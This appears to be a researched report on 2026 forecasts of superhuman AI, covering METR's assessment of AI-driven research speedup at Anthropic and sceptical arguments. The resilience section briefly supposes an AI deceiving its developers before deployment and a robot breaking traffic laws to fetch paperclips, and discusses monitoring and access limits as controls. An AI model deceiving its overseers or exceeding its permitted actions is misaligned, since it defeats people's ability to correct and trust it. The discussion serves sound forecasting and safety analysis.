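The AI Futures Model forecasts progress using a feedback loop between AI and AI research, rather than a constant doubling time. Its main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The modellers estimate how fast computing power and research staff will grow, how much AI speeds up coding, how good AI is at choosing which experiments to run (its "research taste"), and how much effective compute AC would need. More effective compute produces a better AI, which helps researchers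 find better algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute again. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power that better AI does not supply.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made the year's first revision in April. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from three years to one. In the table above, those two changes move AC from May 2031 to June 2029. In the full model, with some smaller changes, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 in January to mid-2030. New data on doubling times justified part of the shift, but the cut in the required horizon was a judgment based on how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed.

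By August the group was unhappy with time horizons as the main input. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI) as alternatives. They prefer uplift, and extrapolate it by assuming that its excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

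The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would bring AC forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.04 delays AC to spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It has also warned against relying on surveys like Anthropic's. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

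All three inputs gave similar dates for AC, which the group took as a "somewhat encouraging sign". The agreement is only mildly encouraging, because coding ability, coding uplift and revenue all rose steeply over the same months, and a temporary burst of progress would have pulled all three dates forward. The forecasters had built the same model but still disagreed widely. Their median dates for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was 90% confident that AC would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

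The group has also graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which companies fully automate coding and reach superintelligence during 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each one a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. The estimate rose to 0.75 with preliminary data in July, and was between 0.7 and 0.9 in the August update.

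The overall pace of 0.65 is an average of widely varying results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on pace with the model behind the scenario but well behind the group's published curve, which contained an error. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 instead of 0.65. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they published each one with its outcome, and the overall result was unflattering. At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's period from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in hiring and computing power moved that period to between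 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These forecasts are mostly based on outside estimates of how much AI is helping AI researchers. METR studied the question from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

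Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

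With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the trend. Scores from newer, unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

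METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

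Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose when it did so. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the material could help rival developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can dispute the factor of 1.9, because METR describes how the result changes under different assumptions, but they have to take the 80% on trust.

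METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These limits are a reason for a second team to repeat the exercise, though they do not suggest that the estimate is too high or too low.

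In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a true value above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

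### From a twofold speedup to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and adding 80% of that increase to the old pace gives roughly 1.7. Dividing the speedup multiplicatively gives nearly the same answer, because 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.

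A factor of 1.7 requires a far larger speedup of the researchers themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works this out for the case where AI doubles overall progress. Capabilities grow through training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of ten, which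 would mean that Anthropic's researchers get ten days of work done each day.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the 1.7-fold speedup and related data to a date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
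| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growing research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group estimates that the AI-driven speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August it found overall progress behind the scenario. The two comparisons concern different quantities, and benchmark scores and revenue can lag behind the scenario while AI's contribution to research is ahead of it.

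The earliest date in the table deserves the least weight. The forecasters produced it by discarding every run of their model in which AI's speedup did not match METR's measurement. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the modeled probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November was below 4%. When something that unlikely under the model seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong, but filtering assumes that both are right and that an unlikely run came true. Lifland and colleagues ask where their model went wrong but reach no firm conclusions. They also found that the date gets later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

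The measurement is imprecise enough to change the estimated speedup from AI considerably. If the true overall pace were 1.3, at the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, AI's 80% share would amount to a speedup of only 1.24, whereas at the high end, a pace of 3, it would be 2.6. The remaining methods don't depend on filtering, and their results cluster between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But most of them extend trends that are about a year old, and one relies on self-reports of the kind METR had criticised in May.

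### Tadepalli's objections

The researcher Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from the fact that METR measured progress in AI research. The forecast of TED-AI requires a further step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. People with long timelines usually dispute this step, arguing, for example, that AI would still have to gather data in fields where data is slow to collect. Nothing in METR's assessment should change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

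This objection seems right, and it limits what the assessment can show about the date premise, which concerns nearly all intellectual tasks. METR's November results on judgment strengthen the objection. Choosing research directions is part of an AI researcher's job, so weak judgment could delay SAR as well as what comes after it.

The second objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli argues that such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to have them run more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend therefore multiplies software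 progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Tadepalli calculates that overall progress would then be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further and supposes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to AI's help. AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. As a rough check, if labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in this model, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

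A forecast needs to separate the effect of extra compute from the effect of AI labour, even if Anthropic may have bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive. AI can multiply research labour by running more copies of itself, while extra compute requires chips, power and money. If compute supplied half the acceleration, the loop in which AI improves AI is weaker than it looked, and progress would slow once a company could no longer expand its experiments faster than before.

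Tadepalli's estimate of Anthropic's labour speedup is the third point of dispute. The estimate uses serial labour acceleration, a measure Greenblatt defined in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A value of 4 means that AI helps a company as much as letting its technical staff work four hours in every hour would. In informal Slack polls, which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji, the reported speedup reached 12 in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used them to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration.

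Tadepalli later calculated that if the speedup were even 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. The 91% figure follows from Greenblatt's exponents, under which a sevenfold rise in labour makes up for an elevenfold cut in compute. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept either trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply a speedup of about 1.3.

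The contrast between 7 and 1.3 is somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out its contribution. They also work at a different company. But the wording of the question clearly matters, and a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll. The OpenAI figure would mean that AI's help speeds up overall progress only about 1.1-fold. Tadepalli expects the truth to be higher, though "not *that* much higher".

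Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has recently closed much of the publicly visible gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, although its research automation results look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If better internal AI were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, since DeepMind may have caught up for other reasons and Anthropic may still have a lead in unreleased models.

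Tadepalli's point about compute also weakens an argument by Tom Davidson, a more sympathetic reader whose toy model Lifland and colleagues also used. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Some economists had argued that a shortage of compute would stop extra labour from helping much. Davidson considers the strong form of that view refuted, because progress doubled while only labour sped up. That refutation fails if experimental compute sped up too. Davidson already thought that compute might become a bottleneck later, and called the intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

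### What would decide the matter

The most useful missing evidence is a history of Anthropic's computing power since early 2024, divided between final training runs and experiments. If experimental compute stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation fails and METR's 80% becomes much more credible. If it grew far above trend, a large part of the 1.7-fold speedup came from compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It has published a snapshot of each and plans to give outside evaluators continuing access, but they would need past figures to tell whether compute growth changed in late 2025.

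An easier test would be to ask Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's question about how much compute or headcount they would give up. Answers near 90% would support the large speedups in Cotra's calculation, and answers near 30% would make those speedups very hard to believe. The comparison should be with both an older model and no AI, to remove the ambiguity in OpenAI's version.

Events will also test the forecasts fairly soon. If AI's help is compounding, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate during 2027. If extra experiments explain most of the gain, the pace should level off when compute growth does. Every date for SAR in the table falls before the end of 2028, so if SAR has not arrived by then, and companies have not deliberately slowed down, that would be strong evidence against these methods. It would be much weaker evidence against the claim that superhuman AI will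 arrive by 2100. Even if SAR arrives early, TED-AI may not follow quickly, and better scores on coding benchmarks will not show whether it will. Progress on tasks like METR's evaluation-design test, where models have so far produced nothing useful, would be more informative.

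## Arguments that superhuman AI is distant or will change society slowly

The forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 or 2028 concern what a system will be able to do inside an AI company. The best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, is mostly about how AI will affect society after that. The Knight First Amendment Institute published this essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in April 2025. They predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will matter little.

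Other critics dispute the dates. Ege Erdil doubts that AI can speed up its own development enough without more chips and data. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, and some AI researchers and cognitive scientists think current methods can't reach human-level intelligence. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

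### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI changes an economy in stages, each of which can only happen so fast. Narayanan (2026) described four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July. First, developers improve the underlying models. Second, companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Third, early users find out what works by experimenting. Fourth, organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

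The main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, left everything else in place, and gained little. Productivity rose only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. AI could be in a similar early period. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

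The lag is longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Caution is reasonable, as one tool for predicting sepsis shows: it looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors had already identified.

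AI also improves more slowly at tasks where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but the process took over two decades because developers could not speed up learning by putting unsafe cars on the roads. In medicine and economic policy, new knowledge often requires experiments on people, and societies are unlikely to let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

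Benchmarks miss most of the difficulty of automating professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, which mainly tests recall of legal knowledge, something language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer and is much harder to score, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts for the same reason. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

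Narayanan's team has since tried to measure part of the gap. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it handles well but can hardly use the second, yet standard benchmarks give both the same score. The team therefore measured reliability separately, based on consistency, tolerance of small changes, awareness of failure and avoidance of irreversible damage. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

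Narayanan also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI reduced coding time to zero, engineers would work at most 1.5 times as fast. This limit wouldn't apply if AI could also help with the other two parts. AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If correct, this suggests that AI already helps with more than coding in AI research.

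### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power, the ability to change one's environment, must increase with them. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, with almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI alone comes out ahead.

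This makes their position on the date premise unclear. The premise is that AI will outperform the best people, but it doesn't specify what tools those people have. If the people work unaided, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of the premise. If the people also have AI, then AI alone must outperform a person directing an equally good AI. That has more or less happened in chess, where the person can do little except defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will happen in few real-world tasks.

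Narayanan and Kapoor's two test cases are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained people are already near the limit in both, because so much of the outcome is chance. Narayanan compares this to the weather, which nobody will ever forecast precisely a year ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. The persuasion prediction is narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly, so an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction. But the prediction leaves out much of what makes persuasion dangerous, because people who are talked into something harmful usually believe it is in their interest.

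A bigger difficulty is that humans may contribute less and less to the partnership. A manager who approves whatever the AI recommends is still using AI, but the AI is in effect making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI will be too unreliable to be good business, and that regulation should cover the rest. Narayanan said in Seoul that a future in which AI owned and ran companies would already be dystopian, however well aligned the AI was. Plenty of people would agree, which gives them a reason to prevent such a future but doesn't show that anyone will.

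### Why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety advice follows from these claims. If harm occurs when people put AI to use, the main defenses should apply at that point. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. Training the model to refuse will either block legitimate requests or fail to stop attackers, whereas email filters and browser warnings work no matter who wrote the message. If adoption is slow, people have time to catch faults. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its developers would take it back for repair long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. If capability and power are separate, people can withhold power from a capable system by restricting its access, monitoring it and making its actions reversible.

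They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI by using export controls, licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Restriction would also leave the world relying on a few models, and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Defenders would lose tools that could find weaknesses in their own systems.

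The alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Measures that build it include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and a healthy free press. Narayanan and Kapoor say these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that another part of their program, encouraging competition and open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They recommend doing this cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

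The case for resilience is strong for phishing and weaker for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which governments have reasons to deploy quickly. Their claim that adoption is slow also fits AI companies poorly, because the staff who build a model can use it for research before the public has heard of it, without approval from a hospital administrator or aviation regulator. A system could deceive its developers at that stage, before diffusion starts. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, partly because AI also improves the methods for detecting it. They may be right, but safety would then depend on the quality of the tests, and slow diffusion would add little protection.

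### Their position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many of the limits on AI's power are external to the system. By July 2026 Narayanan was more conditional, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

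Narayanan doubted that self-improvement would be a discontinuity, and distinguished four achievements that people often conflate: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them guarantees any other. "Self-improvement" could mean anything from automated tuning to replacing the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take ten to fifteen years. In Narayanan's view, current models are already good enough to transform the economy, and the remaining work is to change organisations and laws, which a better model would not do.

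In October, Narayanan was still presenting past technologies as a guide to AI in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to continue improving quickly and write that resilience "must become central". Their first research question is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. They also want to ease the bottlenecks that slow change, which would make their own forecast of slow change less accurate if they succeeded. They argue, for example, that pointing out that clinical trials are slow only starts the analysis, and that the next step is to ask how to make trials faster.

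### How the predictions have fared

The prediction about the economy has held so far. Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts found that AI has had no large effect on total output or employment, despite its rapid technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", but the essay's predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

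The evidence from individual occupations is much the same. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would nearly disappear in five years, but their numbers have grown, and Thompson, a journalist who admires the normal-technology essay, notes that their wages are rising too. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot fully perform any job that existed in 2022. The evidence on translators is less clear. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed them among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in 2026 Narayanan said their employment had remained more or less stable.

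This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who expected superhuman AI soon also expected little economic effect by now. The two camps disagree about what will happen after AI can do whole jobs, and that point has not yet come. AI also appears to be spreading unusually fast. AI companies' revenue has outpaced forecasts, and a speaker on an Epoch AI podcast called the technology's spread "extraordinarily fast", with few of the expected roadblocks. But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, which passed $100 billion in July, is only about a thousandth of world output, so AI can spread faster than earlier technologies and still be too small to affect national statistics.

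Later results in mathematics counted against the sceptics. In the July keynote Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments behind great scientific discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow domains. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written before the autumn's results, judged AI "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, among results that showed both its abilities and its limits. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

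Narayanan offered the account of creativity as a hypothesis, and it fairly clearly went wrong by treating creativity as the perfect example of a task that nobody can verify. In mathematics, nobody has to measure creativity, because a computer can check the proofs, and an AI that produces enough good proofs must be finding the ideas somehow.

The broader distinction between checkable and open-ended work has held up better. Narayanan's group gave each AI agent a few thousand dollars and machine learning problems that human researchers had already solved but not yet published. According to Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design evaluations. Both tests are small, and Narayanan's group plans to repeat its test with newer models.

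### Erdil's case for 2040

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the early dates. Patel interviewed Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion within three years a 10% to 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

Erdil's timeline has become much shorter. In Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the headline claim was that AGI would take another three decades. The milestones may not be identical, but the estimate has changed by roughly fifteen years in less than two years. Erdil's earlier reasons for a longer timeline, as Epoch AI summarised them, included Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy are often the hardest for machines. AI had improved greatly at reasoning, while common sense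 and the ability to act independently lagged. Erdil also pointed to the need for more hardware and a shortage of data on tasks that involve acting over time.

In November the main disagreement was narrower. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find efficiency gains large enough for very fast progress with only the chips and real-world data a company already has, which researchers call a software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo replies that today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear once AI research was automated. This assumes that automated researchers can solve the data problem before it slows them down. Progress in mathematics isn't evidence either way, because a proof needs no new data from the world.

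Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between two researchers, raises a more specific obstacle. Some of the most important algorithms, including the transformer design behind modern language models, improve results only at large scale. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might test the next such idea, see no benefit and discard it. Tom Davidson, one of the participants, does not think data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion. AI companies hold the measurements that could settle the matter.

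Erdil is not sceptical about superhuman AI this century, and both guests told Patel that civilisation needs a plan for it. Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Moravec's paradox suggests that these abilities should come late. If they arrive when Erdil predicts, the argument from common sense and physical skill will be much weaker, and he may revise his median forecast again.

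### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied, and gives several reasons to expect AI's improvement to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping chip density on its historical doubling schedule took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up a process even when every other step gets faster. Finally, physical limits constrain hardware, and exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements in performance.

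In a simple model of AI progress, let R be the total research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of R doubles the efficiency of AI software r times, so that efficiency is proportional to Rʳ. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to Rʳ. Each doubling of R therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Ideas get harder to find, which lowers r, but this prevents an explosion of ever-faster doublings only if it brings r below 1.

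An explosion requires a higher r if research depends on experiments as well as labour. In the model by Ryan Greenblatt that Karthik Tadepalli used, research output rises with labour to the power 0.55 when computing power is fixed. Research then arrives at a rate proportional to R^(0.55r), so r has to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion. A value of 1.5 would produce an explosion if only labour mattered, but a slowdown if experiments mattered as much as Greenblatt assumes. Thorstad and Erdil have a point, because small changes in poorly measured quantities reverse the conclusion.

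METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled shows that AI can already help to speed up AI research. It doesn't refute Thorstad, because one doubling is far from sustained acceleration over several orders of magnitude. But even if Thorstad is right, superhuman AI could still arrive through years of steady improvement. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein 2026), a Google DeepMind essay, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and self-improvement. Thorstad's argument bears mainly on the last. The constraints he describes on ideas and hardware could slow the other three, but a slow route may still lead to superintelligence before 2100.

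### Claims that current methods cannot get there

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He says they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company developing systems that learn how the world works. LeCun still expects human-level AI, and in 2024 he estimated that it would take several years, if not a decade. His disagreement with AI companies is mainly about the method, and if his alternative works, superhuman AI could still arrive well before 2100.

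One of LeCun's arguments was that if a model has a small chance e of going wrong with each word, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never go back and fix one. The second assumption is false for current systems, which check and revise their work, and the autumn's long proofs show that long answers can be correct. The proofs provide little evidence about whether language models understand the physical world well enough to act in it.

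In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the more sweeping claim that nobody could build human-level AI by training it on data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has an ideal learning method and as many examples of human behaviour as it needs. The engineer has to find a program that behaves like a person, but the program only has to match human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They offer a proof that no efficient procedure can solve this problem in general, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

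The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. A problem is hard in general if some possible patterns of behaviour are hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit it. This reply seems decisive against using the theorem as a forecast. The proof uses almost nothing specific to human intelligence, so the same reasoning would appear to rule out learning to hold a fluent conversation, which language models have learned to do.

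Less formal predictions of a limit have also fared poorly. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview, Kokotajlo points out that people have often predicted an imminent "wall" for deep learning and have usually been wrong. This record does not prove that no wall exists, but anyone who predicts one should specify a task that AI will still be failing at and a date.

### Direction and speed

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but also criticises them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each is a claim about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams argues that the best objections show at most that progress will be slower, abilities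 more uneven and change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. None of these objections is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts may be right.

One general reason for scepticism is that extraordinary events are rare, and the fastest transformation in history would be very extraordinary. Williams takes this argument seriously but notes that it can mislead. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025. Low starting odds are reasonable as long as forecasters raise them when evidence arrives.

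Williams's point about direction covers most of the objections above, but he sets aside critics who think machines could never replicate human abilities, a position close to the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. The table shows which claims each objection disputes.

| Critic | Superhuman AI this century | Superhuman AI within a few years | Rapid social change once it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
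| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt that AI alone would beat people using AI | Mostly leave open | Deny |
| Erdil | Accepts | Thinks unlikely | Accepts as a serious possibility |
| Thorstad | Leaves open | Doubts the main route to it | Doubts an explosion |
| LeCun | Accepts, with different methods | Denies for language models | Separate question |
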